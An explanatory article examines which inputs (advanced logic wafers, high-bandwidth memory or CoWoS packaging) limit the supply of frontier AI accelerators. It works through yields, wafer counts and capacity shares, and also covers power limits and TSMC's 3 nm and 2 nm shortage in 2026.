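# Which semiconductor bottlenecks limit the supply of frontier AI chips, and does mature-node capacity matter?

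## What is a frontier AI chip made of, and what is a mature node?

A frontier AI chip is a data-centre accelerator, such as an Nvidia GPU or a Google TPU, that companies use to train and run the most capable AI models. Customers buy it as a package, which holds several pieces of silicon from different factories on a common base. *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, lists three critical parts. Logic silicon does the arithmetic, high-bandwidth memory (HBM) stores data and feeds it to the logic, and advanced packaging joins the two. TSMC, the Taiwanese manufacturer, makes the logic and does most of the packaging. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make the memory.

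Most of the world's chip factories, or fabs, run older processes than those TSMC uses for AI logic. Whether their capacity affects the supply of AI chips depends partly on which parts of the package they can make, so it helps to follow one accelerator through production.

### From blank wafer to server

Nvidia's B300, also called Blackwell Ultra, is a convenient example because its design is public and it sells in volume. Epoch AI's *Methodology* estimates that it made up 63% of Nvidia's unit sales by the last quarter of 2025.

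A frontier AI chip starts as a wafer, a polished disc of silicon 300 mm across. TSMC is a foundry, a company that makes chips other companies design. In its fab, machines lay thin films on the wafer, project a circuit pattern onto them with light (lithography), etch the pattern in, and repeat the cycle for layer after layer. A node is a generation of this process. Nodes are named in nanometres, and a smaller number means a newer process that fits more transistors into the same area, but the number no longer matches any length on the chip. The names have also become loose enough that sources classify the same process differently. Nvidia says the B300 is made on TSMC's 4NP process, which TSMC markets as 4 nm, while Epoch AI counts 4NP as part of the 5 nm family and prices the wafers accordingly.

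From here on, "leading-edge" means the 5 nm class and newer (TSMC's N5, N4, N3 and N2). Mass production at these nodes requires extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which only ASML of the Netherlands builds (Lin, *Beyond TSMC and EUV*).

After patterning, the wafer holds a grid of identical rectangles, which are cut apart into dies. A lithography machine can expose only a limited area at a time. This area, called the reticle limit, is a little over 800 mm², calculated from the sizes in TSMC's *CoWoS*. Nvidia wanted more silicon than that, so the B300 has two reticle-sized dies with 208 billion transistors in total. A link carrying 10 terabytes a second lets software treat the two dies as one GPU.

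Not every die works. Yield is the share that does, and it falls as dies get larger, since a bigger rectangle is more likely to contain a defect. Epoch AI gives 50–85% as the usual range for logic dies at advanced nodes. It converts between chips and wafers with a simple formula, which turned round to give output reads:

*accelerators = wafers × accelerators' worth of dies per wafer × die yield × packaging yield*

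The round numbers in this example are illustrative, not TSMC's. A 300 mm wafer has the area of about 80 reticle-sized dies, but rectangular dies leave unused space around its round edge, so this example assumes 60 fit. At 70% yield, 42 work, enough for 21 two-die GPUs. If packaging then ruins 5% of those GPUs, about 20 reach the customer. On these assumptions, a production line that handles 10,000 wafers a month would support about 200,000 GPUs a month.

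Fab capacity is usually measured in wafers per month (wpm), a figure that is easy to misread without the wafer diameter and the node. A 200 mm wafer has less than half the area of a 300 mm one, and 65 nm capacity cannot produce B300 logic dies at any volume. The figure also normally describes how many wafers a fab could process, so the number it actually processes depends on utilisation, the share of capacity in use.

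The memory comes from other companies' fabs. HBM consists of thin dies of DRAM, the ordinary working memory of computers, stacked vertically with connections running down through the stack, so that a lot of data can move at once over a very short distance. The B300 carries 288 GB of it in eight stacks of twelve dies, for a total of 96 memory dies beside two logic dies. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make the memory dies on dedicated DRAM processes with their own sequence of generations, so foundry labels such as "5 nm" don't apply to them.

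Logic and memory now need more wires between them than conventional packaging can provide. The interposer, a thin wiring layer under the dies, supplies them. It is traditionally made of silicon, often contains no transistors, and can be made on quite old equipment. AnandTech's *3DFabric*, which predates the Blackwell chips, reports that silicon interposers are often made on a 65 nm process or a similar one. A package with leading-edge logic can therefore also contain mature-node silicon.

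TSMC joins the chip's components with a process called CoWoS, short for chip-on-wafer-on-substrate. TSMC's *HPC Wafer Level System Integration* calls it a "chip-last" process, in which the interposer is made first and the logic dies and HBM stacks are attached afterwards. Packaging therefore cannot begin until the HBM has arrived, and Epoch AI assumes that when a package fails, its good logic dies and memory are scrapped with it.

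CoWoS exists in several versions, which need different amounts of old-process silicon. CoWoS-S uses one large silicon interposer, up to about 2,700 mm² according to TSMC. The B300's two reticle-sized dies and eight HBM stacks would nearly fill that area, covering about 2,600 mm² before any gaps if each stack measures 11 by 11 mm, as Epoch AI assumes. TSMC recommends other versions for larger packages, and Blackwell uses CoWoS-L. In CoWoS-L, most of the interposer is moulded material with copper wiring, and small silicon bridges sit only where the connections are densest. TSMC matches the bridges' metal layers and wire spacing to those of CoWoS-S, so they can probably be made with a similar class of process, but they use much less silicon than a full silicon interposer.

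The interposer's size also means that packaging wafers and logic wafers aren't equivalent units of capacity. By area, a 300 mm wafer fits at most 26 interposers of 2,700 mm², compared with about 80 logic dies. Comparing 50,000 wpm of CoWoS with 50,000 wpm of logic is therefore of little use until both are converted to the number of accelerators they can supply.

TSMC does not have to make every interposer itself. In October 2026, GlobalFoundries (2026) announced that it would produce silicon interposers for CoWoS at its plant in Malta, New York, and begin ramping up volume production in the first half of 2028. GlobalFoundries has no leading-edge process, so it could not make the B300's logic dies, but it can supply the interposers that go under such dies.

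The next component is the substrate, a rigid multilayer base that spreads the package's tiny contacts out to a spacing a circuit board can accept. It has no transistors, so it has no node. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia is bankrolling AI accelerator supply chain buildout to reserve production capacity* names Ibiden, Unimicron and Samsung Electro-Mechanics as suppliers to Nvidia. It also describes final assembly, in which firms such as Amkor mount the finished module on the substrate and enclose it. The packages then go to King Yuan Electronics (KYEC) in Taiwan, which tests nearly all of Nvidia's chips. Testing takes a lot of machine time, and Tom's Hardware's *TSMC reportedly weighs 20% CoWoS price increase* relays a claim that a Blackwell GPU takes three to four times as long to test as its predecessor, Hopper.

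A tested B300 has to be mounted on a board before it can run. It draws up to 1,400 watts, and the board needs a set of cheaper chips, many of them from mature nodes, to deliver that power at a steady voltage. Nvidia pairs two B300s with one of its Grace processors on each board, and 36 of these boards make a GB300 NVL72 rack with 72 GPUs. Contract manufacturers and server brands build these systems. For the next generation, GamesBeat's *Nvidia Vera Rubin ramps into full production for fall launch* lists Foxconn, Quanta, Wistron and Dell among more than two dozen companies.

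Epoch AI assumes that TSMC completes the logic wafer about ten weeks before the finished accelerator ships. Wafer testing and cutting take one to four of those weeks, and packaging, final assembly and test take about eight more. Accelerator sales in one quarter therefore mostly reflect wafers and packaging capacity from the quarter before.

The B300's successor, the Rubin GPU, moves its logic to TSMC's 3 nm process and has eight stacks of HBM4, the next memory generation, according to Lapedus in *Foundryecosystem Report*. Rubin still uses CoWoS, and Nvidia began shipping Rubin-based racks in volume in the second half of 2026.

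### Where "mature" begins

Everyone agrees that 65 nm is mature and 3 nm is not. In between, the line moves with whoever is drawing it.

One definition of mature chips is eCFR's *Legacy semiconductor*, from the US federal rules on chip subsidies, which covers logic chips "of the 28-nanometer generation or older". DRAM has a separate test based on half-pitch, which is half the distance between repeating features. The definition also includes a wafer-diameter test, 200 mm or smaller for silicon, but it applies to plants that produce blank wafers. A fab that makes 28 nm logic on 300 mm wafers is therefore still a legacy fab under this rule, even though people often casually associate "mature" with "200 mm".

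Another common definition counts everything above 16 nm as mature, because TSMC switched from flat to fin-shaped transistors at about that point. A third defines only the advanced end, as 7 nm and below, and groups everything else together. A 14 nm fab is therefore "mature" in one publication and "advanced" in another.

Definitions of the leading edge also vary, which complicates Epoch AI's estimate of TSMC's share of leading-edge capacity. Analysts often put TSMC's share of "advanced-node" capacity at roughly 90%, but that figure may include 7 nm, which Epoch AI excludes from its count, so it uses a range of 85% to 95%.

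Here, "mature node" means 28 nm and older. Nodes between mature and leading-edge, from 22 nm down to 7 nm, are identified by number. Sources that use a different cutoff are flagged.

The 28 nm line is reasonable for counting capacity, but it isn't a strict technical boundary. Lin notes that immersion deep-ultraviolet (DUV) scanners, the generation of lithography before EUV, are among the only machines that can produce 28 nm devices. SMIC, China's largest foundry, reportedly used the same class of machine to make 7 nm chips for Huawei phones. Some of the tools in a mature fab can therefore help make more advanced chips, though a fab needs much more than scanners to make them.

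### Bottlenecks and chokepoints

People often use these two words as synonyms, and policy arguments go wrong when they do.

A bottleneck is the input whose shortage limits total output at a given time. If HBM is the bottleneck, another thousand logic wafers produce no additional accelerators, because there is no memory for the extra dies. The bottleneck can change quickly. According to Epoch AI, it shifted from packaging to memory within about a year.

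A chokepoint is an input with so few suppliers that a government can restrict it, even if it is not scarce. Whether an input is a chokepoint depends on who makes it and which governments have jurisdiction over those suppliers. These conditions usually take years to change.

Design software is the clearest example of a chokepoint that is not a bottleneck. Engineers cannot lay out a modern chip without electronic design automation (EDA) tools. Lin puts the US share of that market at 96%, using data from around 2021, so Washington could plausibly cut a foreign chip designer off from most of these tools. But EDA does not limit how many B300s TSMC can make next month, because another copy of a program costs almost nothing and a finished design works for every wafer. Lin also cautions that software and intellectual property are easier to transfer than physical equipment, so a dominant market share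 may overstate how well a restriction would hold.

HBM was both the scarcest part of an AI chip in late 2025 and already under export control. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2024), the US Commerce Department's export-control office, required compliance with its HBM rules from 31 December 2024. According to Epoch AI, those controls effectively closed the Chinese market to the memory makers, two of which are South Korean.

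Compute governance is policy that steers AI development by measuring, allocating or restricting computing power. Chokepoints in chip production make it feasible. Chips suit this purpose because they are physical objects made in a small number of factories, while models and algorithms are files that anyone can copy. But the policy depends on accurate knowledge of how chips are produced, and existing US rules already rely on such knowledge. *Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (Federal Register, 2023) explains restrictions on tools essential to making "advanced-node" chips. Applying them requires knowing which fabs could make such chips and with what equipment. *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2025) works through foundries and packaging companies, so it depends on knowing which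 companies those are. Epoch AI's *AI chip components documentation* describes a licensing policy for Nvidia's H200, an older accelerator, under which exports to China must not reduce the semiconductor capacity available to US customers. Checking that condition requires estimates of how much logic, memory and packaging an H200 uses, and how much of each the world can make.

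## How can one tell which component limits supply?

Finding the bottleneck means comparing the supply of each input with the amount that one accelerator needs. If *S* is the supply and *a* is the amount per accelerator, then

*output = the smallest of: S ÷ a for logic, S ÷ a for memory, S ÷ a for packaging*

Suppose suppliers can deliver enough logic for 10 million accelerators, enough packaging for 8 million and enough memory for 6 million. Memory then limits output to 6 million, and doubling the supply of logic or packaging would not change that. More memory would raise output, but only to 8 million, where packaging becomes the limit.

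*When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer* (2026), from the Institute for Progress (IFP), a US think tank, uses the same rule to estimate how much exports of Nvidia's older H200 would reduce the supply of chips to American buyers. An H200 carries six stacks of HBM3E, the memory generation before HBM4, and Nvidia's newer B200 carries eight. If those stacks are the scarce input and their supply can't grow, every 100,000 H200s use up the memory for 75,000 B200s. IFP treats this as a maximum. If packaging were scarcer than memory, the ratio would depend instead on how many of each chip fit on a CoWoS wafer.

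### Lags and inventories

Applying the rule requires comparing supplies that could have gone into the same chips. TSMC makes the logic before packaging starts, so those supplies come from different dates. Epoch AI's lag for logic is ten weeks in the work cited earlier and 12 or 16 in other publications, while its lag for memory and packaging stays at about eight. The choice of lag matters most for inputs whose supply is growing quickly. Epoch AI estimates that CoWoS capacity rose from about 39,000 to 66,000 wpm during 2025, so misdating it by eight weeks would change the estimated supply by roughly 8%.

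Because companies hold inventory, their sales don't exactly track the supply of parts. A company can ship more accelerators than its suppliers' current output allows by drawing down stock, or it can use scarce parts on chips it doesn't sell. In April 2025, US export restrictions left Nvidia with an estimated 600,000 to 700,000 unsold H20s, a model for the Chinese market. Epoch AI also cites a Reuters report that Nvidia held about 700,000 H200s at the end of that year. These chips used logic, memory and packaging but didn't appear in sales, so Epoch AI adds them back when it estimates how much of these components Nvidia used.

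Stock levels are an unreliable guide to which component limits supply, because buyers hoard scarce parts and plentiful ones pile up too. Nvidia had $3.8 billion of raw materials on its books in January 2026. Epoch AI assumes that about half of the GPU-related portion was HBM, partly because the shortage gave Nvidia a reason to buy early.

### What a million accelerators need

The B200 is a good worked example because Epoch AI has published the yields it assumes in estimating the chip's cost. The B200 has two logic dies of about 800 mm² each and 192 GB of HBM3E in eight stacks. TechInsights' teardown, *NVIDIA Blackwell B200 High Performance Interconnect and Packaging Analysis* (2025), confirms the number of stacks.

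A standard approximation gives the number of whole dies on a round wafer:

*dies per wafer ≈ π(d/2)² ÷ A − πd ÷ √(2A)*

Here *d* is the usable diameter and *A* is the area of one die. The first term divides the wafer's usable area by the die's area, and the second subtracts the incomplete dies around the edge. Epoch AI assumes that the outer 3 mm is unusable, so *d* is 294 mm. For an 800 mm² die the formula gives 84.9 − 23.1 = 61.8, which rounds down to 61 whole dies.

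Some of the 61 will have defects. If defects fall at random and any one of them ruins a die, then

*die yield = e^(−A × D)*

where *D* is the number of defects per unit of area. Epoch AI's central estimate for the B200 die is a 60% yield, within a range of 40–70%. That corresponds to about 0.064 defects per square centimetre. At the same defect density, a die half the size would yield about 77%. The formula is a simplification, since designers can often switch off a faulty block and sell the rest of the die.

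Epoch AI puts packaging yield between 65% and 95%. At the midpoint of 80%, TSMC has to start 1.25 million packages to finish a million, and each failure also destroys two good dies and eight memory stacks.

The last number needed is how many packages fit on a CoWoS wafer. Two 800 mm² dies placed end to end form a block of about 52 by 31 mm. A column of four memory stacks, each 11 mm square, fits along either side, which brings the total to about 52 by 53 mm. With small gaps, a 54 mm square seems a reasonable guess. Sixteen such squares fit within the usable diameter, in rows of three, five, five and three. (The dies-per-wafer formula works badly for pieces this large, so it's better to count them directly.)

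| Input for 1 million working B200s | Calculation | Central result | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logic wafers | 1.25 million × 2 ÷ 0.60 ÷ 61 | about 68,000 | 49,000–126,000 |
| CoWoS wafers | 1.25 million ÷ 16 | about 78,000 | 66,000–96,000 |
| HBM stacks | 1.25 million × 8 | 10 million | 8.4–12.3 million |
| HBM cost, at $15 per GB | 1.25 million × 192 GB × $15 | $3.6 billion | $2.8–5.0 billion |

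These results are calculated from Epoch AI's parameters and are not Epoch AI's own estimates. The ends of each range assume that all the yields are at their best or worst values at once, along with the memory price ($14–17 per GB) in the last row, so the ranges are wider than the likely outcomes. True requirements for 2025 were probably nearer the low end, because a mask change had fixed the early yield problems with CoWoS-L by late 2024, according to Epoch AI's later methodology.

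### Comparing needs with supply in 2025

Epoch AI has also estimated how much of each input existed and who used it. Its study covers the accelerators that the four largest AI chip designers (Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon) produced in 2025.

No company publishes the total supply of any of the three inputs, so Epoch AI infers them. For logic, it divides TSMC's revenue from each node by an estimated price per wafer, then scales up to include other manufacturers. In the last quarter of 2025, for example, TSMC earned $8.01 billion from 3 nm wafers. At an estimated $20,000 each, that is about 400,000 wafers, and if TSMC has 90% of the market, the world total is about 445,000. SemiAnalysis, a semiconductor research firm, put TSMC's 3 nm shipments that quarter at 385,000, within 4% of Epoch AI's estimate for TSMC. For memory, Epoch AI starts from Micron's figures for the whole HBM market, $18 billion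 in 2024 and $35 billion in 2025. For packaging, it interpolates between analysts' estimates of TSMC's capacity at the end of each year.

The next step is to shift the period for each supply back to account for its lag. With a lag of about 16 weeks, 2025 accelerators drew on the supply of logic wafers from roughly September 2024 to August 2025, which was 3.2 to 3.5 million. With a lag of about 8 weeks, they drew on a supply of 580,000 to 625,000 CoWoS wafers and $31.6 billion of HBM.

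On the demand side, Epoch AI divides each designer's chip revenue by an average selling price to get the number of chips, adds an allowance for Nvidia's and AMD's inventories, and multiplies by the parts each chip needs. Many of these numbers are guesses within a range, so Epoch AI runs a Monte Carlo simulation, which picks a random value for each uncertain parameter and calculates the resulting share of supply. The current version repeats this 10,000 times, according to Epoch AI's *FAQ*. The estimate is the median result, and the uncertainty range is the middle 90% of results.

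Epoch AI found that the four designers consumed over 90% of the world's CoWoS capacity and over 90% of its HBM by value, but only about 12% of its advanced logic. It concludes that packaging and memory were the main limits on AI chip production in 2025.

A rough way to check this is to divide those supplies by the requirements above. The table below shows how many accelerators each input could have supported if all of it had gone into a single model. The B300 column assumes the same dies, layout, yields and memory price as the B200, but 288 GB of memory instead of 192 GB.

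| Input | B200s it could support | B300s it could support |
|---|---|---|
| Advanced logic | 49 million | 49 million |
| CoWoS | 7.7 million | 7.7 million |
| HBM | 8.8 million | 5.9 million |

These figures are again arithmetic, not estimates of actual production, which was a mix of many chips. The logic row is too high because it counts 3 nm wafers, which neither chip can use. But half that figure would still be enough for over 24 million accelerators, so logic was far from being the limit as long as AI designers could buy the wafers. Packaging and memory are much closer together. For the B200, a slightly different interposer size or memory price could reverse their order, while for the B300, memory is clearly scarcer. Packaging yield doesn't affect the ranking, since a failed package wastes all three inputs in the same proportion.

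So the bottleneck can move without any change in supply, just because Nvidia puts more memory on each chip. Epoch AI's quarterly estimates show something like this happening, alongside a rapid expansion of packaging:

| Share used by the four designers | CoWoS | HBM |
|---|---|---|
| Q4 2024 | 98% | about 64% |
| Q1 2025 | 99% | about 85% |
| Q3 2025 | 86% | 92% |
| Q4 2025 | 84% | 97% |

In a May 2026 article, Epoch AI describes packaging as the major bottleneck in late 2024 and early 2025, followed by memory. Epoch AI expects advanced logic to become a more serious limit over the next few years as accelerators move to 3 nm.

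The same article puts the designers' share of CoWoS at roughly 80–85%, below the study's figure of over 90%, mainly because the two figures cover different months. The lower figure covers the period after TSMC's expansion, from the second quarter of 2025. The study's period starts in November 2024, so it includes the months when supply was tightest. For all of 2025, the newer methodology gives about 87% for CoWoS, 90% for HBM and 10% for logic. Epoch AI also revised its lags and its treatment of unfinished chips between versions, so the two figures wouldn't match exactly even over the same period.

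The annual figures agree fairly well with outside estimates. Epoch AI puts Nvidia's share of HBM in 2025 at 69%, and the market researcher TrendForce puts it at 68%. The largest disagreement is over Google, for which Epoch AI estimates 81,000 CoWoS wafers in 2025. JP Morgan's figure is 96,000, but it covers everything packaged for Google's design partner Broadcom and may include other customers' chips. The quarterly figures are less reliable. The 97% for HBM, for instance, depends heavily on how much of Nvidia's January 2026 inventory one assigns to the previous quarter.

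Epoch AI updated the dataset on 23 July 2026, but the documented estimates stop at the end of 2025, so they cannot show what limits production in late 2026, when logic supply is much tighter.

### Does a high share mean a bottleneck?

Epoch AI's conclusion about 2025 is probably right, but AI chip designers' shares of HBM and CoWoS don't establish it on their own. Suppliers make both almost entirely for AI chips, so these designers would have a large share of each even if supply exceeded demand.

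Epoch AI also measures the four designers' CoWoS use as a share of TSMC's capacity, but their HBM purchases as a share of sales. Idle packaging lines would lower the CoWoS share, but the designers could have bought 97% of the HBM sold even if the memory makers had left half their lines idle. The case for a memory shortage therefore needs other evidence, such as SK Hynix and Micron having sold out for the year.

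A lower share can be just as misleading, because the remaining supply may not be spare. In the last quarter of 2024, about 36% of the HBM supply, worth $2.65 billion, did not go to the four designers, but much of it was not spare because Chinese companies were stockpiling before US export controls took effect. SemiAnalysis estimates that Samsung shipped them around 7 million stacks in December alone. Averages across product types can also hide shortages. Industry reports from mid-2025 describe unsold CoWoS-S building up while the CoWoS-L that Blackwell needs remained scarce, which a combined figure of 83–86% does not show.

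What the share does measure is how far AI companies can grow by outbidding other buyers. If they hold a share *s* of a fixed supply, the most they can add by taking everyone else's is

*maximum increase = (1 − s) ÷ s*

AI chips used 12% of advanced logic capacity, so their use could in principle grow by more than 700% before they had to wait for new capacity. They used 90% of CoWoS capacity and 97% of HBM, which left room for growth of only 11% and 3%. This is why Epoch AI calls logic a "softer constraint" in 2024 and 2025, even though TSMC's customers were already using most of the advanced logic capacity.

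The formula overstates how easily one buyer can outbid another. *American AI Companies Can’t Get Enough Chips* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, notes that long-term contracts can make extra capacity unavailable at any price. TSMC also reserves some capacity for dependable customers such as Apple, even when that means accepting less money, and it reportedly turned down requests from Nvidia and Broadcom for more. According to IFP, large customers start discussing advanced-node capacity with TSMC two to three years before production, while HBM buyers negotiate roughly 6 to 12 months ahead. A designer can reassign capacity within its own allocation much faster. In March 2026, Nvidia reportedly switched TSMC capacity from the H200 to Rubin. New fabs take two to four years.

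AI chips also need memory and packaging, so securing more wafers does not guarantee more finished chips. Chiam, Xie and Wang (2026) calculate in *The Great AI Silicon Shortage*, a SemiAnalysis article, that moving a quarter of the 3 nm wafers planned for smartphones in 2026 to AI would provide the logic for about 700,000 more Rubin GPUs. They add that Nvidia would still need matching memory and packaging.

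Chiam and colleagues also note that TSMC plans its packaging capacity around its expected logic output, since it has no reason to build CoWoS lines for wafers it can't make. If suppliers size their investments to one another in this way, several inputs will often run close to their limits together, which makes it harder to identify a single bottleneck. IFP does describe all three inputs as constrained in 2026. Relieving the scarcest one may then add few chips before another becomes the limit.

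Individual companies can also face different bottlenecks. A designer with plenty of wafers but too little packaging cannot easily swap with a rival that has the opposite shortage, so total output may fall below what worldwide supplies would allow. CNAS reports that a shortage of CoWoS packaging led analysts to cut their forecast of Google's 2026 production from 4 million chips to 3 million, even as packaging was easing for the industry as a whole.

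A component's cost is a poor guide to whether it limits supply. Epoch AI estimates that HBM rose from 52% of AI chip component costs in early 2024 to 63% in late 2025, but that share measures spending. A shortage can raise prices, but a cheap part can also hold up production. CNAS recounts that in 2021 carmakers left vehicles worth tens of thousands of dollars unfinished because they lacked chips that cost a few dollars each.

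### Chips or electricity?

The minimum rule also applies to data centres. An accelerator is useless until someone installs it in a building with enough electricity, so whichever is scarcer, chips or powered buildings, limits how much computing capacity comes online.

CNAS judges that electricity was the most common limit in 2024 and 2025, and that chips became the tighter limit in 2026. The timing varied by company. Microsoft still described energy as its main concern in late 2025, while OpenAI executives said in early 2026 that their limit had moved from power to chips. Stratechery quotes TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, as saying in January 2026 that cloud companies had started working on their power supply five or six years earlier and were now telling him that TSMC's silicon was the bottleneck.

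Most of this evidence comes from executives, and both buyers and sellers of chips have reasons to talk about shortages. Rental prices are more objective. CNAS finds that renting an H100, a 2023 Nvidia GPU, cost more in 2026 than it had several years earlier. This suggests that computing power is scarce, but it doesn't show whether the cause is a shortage of chips or of electricity.

Electricity is also unlikely to have been the limit for everyone in 2024 and 2025, because buyers without power would have had little reason to take almost all of TSMC's packaging output. Some companies probably had power but lacked chips, while others had chips but lacked power. CNAS adds that a company that expects to run short of power orders fewer chips, which gives chipmakers less reason to expand.

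## Why is leading-edge wafer capacity short?

In 2025, AI chip designers used only about 12% of the world's advanced logic, so there was plenty more they could buy by outbidding phone and PC makers. By March 2026, Chiam and colleagues considered wafer fabrication, for both logic and memory, a tighter limit than packaging.

### The move to 3 nm

The 12% average combines different figures for different nodes. Until 2026, most accelerators used TSMC's 5 nm class, while phones and PCs took most of its 3 nm output. Then the large designers moved to 3 nm within about a year. Nvidia's Rubin, Google's TPU v7 and v8, Amazon's Trainium3 and Meta's MTIA all use it. AMD moved earlier, with its MI350X, and its MI400 uses 2 nm for the compute dies and 3 nm for some other parts. Chips that work alongside accelerators also moved to 3 nm, including Nvidia's Vera processor, the switches that connect GPUs,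 and the signal processors in fast optical links.

Chiam and colleagues estimate that AI hardware will take just under 60% of TSMC's 3 nm output in 2026 and 86% in 2027. These estimates come from SemiAnalysis's own models of chip shipments and fab output, not from TSMC. If AI buyers took every remaining 3 nm wafer, they could increase their supply by 67% at a 60% share, but by only 16% at an 86% share. The equivalent figure for all advanced logic in 2025 was over 700%, although the comparison is loose because that figure uses Epoch AI's count, which covers only accelerators, while SemiAnalysis also counts processors and networking chips. AI buyers won't have to outbid other customers for part of the increase to 86%, because some phone makers were already planning to move to 2 nm.

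Each accelerator also needs more logic silicon than before. Nvidia's Hopper GPUs had one reticle-sized die, while Blackwell and Rubin have two, so the same number of GPUs takes about twice as many wafers. *台積電法說四大焦點 穩定軍心* (周, 2026) reports that TSMC already produces CoWoS packages 5.5 times the reticle limit and plans to offer 14 times in 2028. The larger packages would have room for more logic dies as well as more memory.

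By rough arithmetic, Epoch AI's 12% corresponds to about 400,000 advanced wafers for accelerators in 2025. SemiAnalysis's figure of 385,000 3 nm wafers for the last quarter of that year would be about 1.5 million a year. If AI takes just under 60% of that, it needs roughly 900,000 wafers at 3 nm alone. That excludes the wafers for Blackwell, which Chiam and colleagues expect to outsell Rubin in 2026.

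Phones are the main remaining source of 3 nm wafers that could be diverted to AI chips, and will use an estimated 437,000 in 2026. SemiAnalysis calculates that a quarter of these wafers would supply 700,000 more Rubin GPUs, which is only six or seven per wafer. The die sizes and yields used above for the B200 would give about 15. The processors and switches in a Rubin system may account for some of the difference, and yields may be lower on a new design, but the estimate of 700,000 looks conservative.

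Expensive memory was raising the price of phones, which gave phone makers a reason to give up wafers. CNAS cites analysts who expect the smartphone market to shrink by 13% in 2026 and the PC market by 11%. But TSMC's smartphone revenue rose by 10% between the second and third quarters, according to Market Business News' *TSMC forecasts another sales jump after profit rises 68.7%*. New phones usually launch in the autumn, so this rise doesn't rule out a decline over the year, but it does show that phone makers had not yet released much capacity.

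### How full are the 3 nm and 2 nm lines?

TSMC reports revenue by node but not wafer capacity or utilisation, so outsiders have to estimate both. The 385,000 wafers in late 2025 come to about 128,000 a month. CNAS, working from SemiAnalysis's data, estimates that 3 nm utilisation rose from around 70% in early 2025 to near or above 100% from late 2025. These figures imply a 3 nm capacity of roughly 130,000 wafers a month at the end of that year. Chiam and colleagues' own text gives a later date for utilisation passing 100%, the second half of 2026.

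A fab can run above 100% of its rated capacity because the rating allows for downtime. CNAS reports that TSMC has delayed maintenance to get more wafers out of its machines. TSMC also sends some 3 nm layers to other fabs for processing. Neither method can increase output much for long.

TSMC also describes a shortage, though less precisely. On the July *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026), chief executive C.C. Wei called the gap between demand and supply very big but declined to put a number on it. In October he said the gap was still large, though TSMC was planning cautiously for 2027 because of weak consumer markets, according to UDN's *台積：獲利能力沒上限 AI供需缺口仍大將全力擴產* (2026).

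The revenue figures from these calls show how quickly TSMC's output is changing:

| TSMC in 2026 | Q1 | Q2 | Q3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total revenue | about $35.9 billion | $40.2 billion | $46.7 billion |
| 2 nm, share of wafer revenue | none | 3% | 8% |
| 3 nm | 25% | 30% | 33% |
| 5 nm class | 36% | 33% | 28% |

Multiplying the shares by total revenue implies that 3 nm sales rose by about 70% in two quarters. The figure is approximate because some of TSMC's revenue doesn't come from wafers, and prices and delivery dates also affect sales. Even so, 3 nm output almost certainly grew a lot, and TSMC is short of capacity because demand has grown faster.

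TSMC's 2 nm process entered volume production in late 2025 and brought in at most $3.7 billion in the third quarter of 2026. At an illustrative price of $30,000 per wafer, 50% above Epoch AI's price for 3 nm, that is at most about 40,000 wafers a month. TSMC expects the annual capacity of its 2 nm family to more than double in 2027, according to NOWnews' *台積電法說會重點一次看！營收、獲利單季新高 德州擴廠有新進展* (2026). Earlier in 2026, a TSMC chart projected growth of around 70% a year from 2026 to 2028, and in July Wei said the projected growth rate was now higher.

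Supply-chain reports give some detail on who gets the wafers but mostly rely on unnamed sources. Chen (2026), in *TSMC 3nm, 2nm, and CoWoS stay tight*, reports that Nvidia and Apple still dominated TSMC's allocation in September, while Annapurna, Amazon's chip design unit, had gained 3 nm capacity. TechInsights' *Industry Performance (TCI Graphics)* (2026) describes 3 nm as fully booked through 2027. CNAS cites a South Korean newspaper's report that customers have reserved all of TSMC's 2 nm capacity through 2028.

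Nobody has a reliable figure for the size of the shortage. In November 2025, Wei said demand for advanced nodes was about three times what TSMC could produce. On the July 2026 call, a Deutsche Bank analyst said he and his peers were assuming demand 30% to 50% above supply at 3 nm and below. Creative Strategies' *The GPU Tsunami* gives a rough figure of 10% to 20%. These estimates measure different things, and customers who fear a shortage tend to order more than they need. Wei joked in July that every customer tells him the truth, but "all the truth together is not a truth." Full production lines are better evidence of a shortage than order books, though they don't show how much more TSMC could sell.

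It is just as uncertain when the shortage will end. CNAS quotes Wei as saying in April that supply would not meet demand until 2027. When an analyst asked in July whether TSMC would still be short of capacity at the end of 2027, Wei replied that he expected strong demand until 2029 or 2030, perhaps with a dip along the way.

### Why didn't TSMC build sooner?

CNAS blames much of the shortage on low investment in 2023 and 2024. AI spending took off after OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022, yet TSMC's capital expenditure was lower in both 2023 and 2024 than in 2022. Chiam and colleagues, who also use company filings, find that TSMC's spending passed its earlier peak only in 2025. Since a fab takes two to four years to build, higher spending in 2023 and 2024 could have provided capacity for 2026.

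TSMC had recently seen how orders can overstate demand. Early in the pandemic, carmakers and electronics companies cancelled orders, then found that chipmakers had given their capacity to others. Many therefore placed duplicate orders. Chipmakers expanded to meet this inflated demand and were left with idle capacity and heavy losses. Wei said in January 2026 that he was "very nervous" about whether AI demand was real, and that a careless expansion would be a disaster for TSMC.

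Fear of overbuilding is only part of the explanation. By CNAS's figures, about 30% of 3 nm capacity was idle in early 2025, so there was no obvious need for another 3 nm fab in 2023 or 2024. Most AI chips still used the 5 nm class. TSMC says it knows its customers' product plans several years ahead, so it must have known they would move to 3 nm, but it probably misjudged how many chips they would want.

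TSMC also bears most of the cost of building too much capacity, since an empty fab loses money for years. A shortage mostly hurts its customers. AI companies lose sales, but they have few other places to buy wafers. A JPMorgan analyst suggested on the July call that a long shortage is bad for a market leader too, because it invites competition. Wei agreed that TSMC considers competitors when it plans capacity.

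Prices don't resolve the shortage either. Wei said that TSMC would not suddenly raise prices four- or fivefold because its customers could not survive that. TSMC therefore relies largely on allocation to decide who gets scarce wafers, and long-term commitments limit how quickly it can change those allocations. A large price rise might move wafers to AI buyers sooner and would make new fabs look more profitable, but it would not create a fab in 2026.

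TSMC is now spending much more. Focus Taiwan's *TSMC raises 2026 sales growth forecast to 44%, leaves capex unchanged* (2026) reports that the company raised its 2026 capital budget in July from $52–56 billion to $60–64 billion, with 70–80% for advanced processes, and left that range unchanged in October. Some of the increase pays for more expensive tools rather than additional ones. TSMC had spent $40.6 billion by the end of September, so to reach the bottom of its range it would have to spend at least $19.4 billion in the last quarter, 40% more than in the third.

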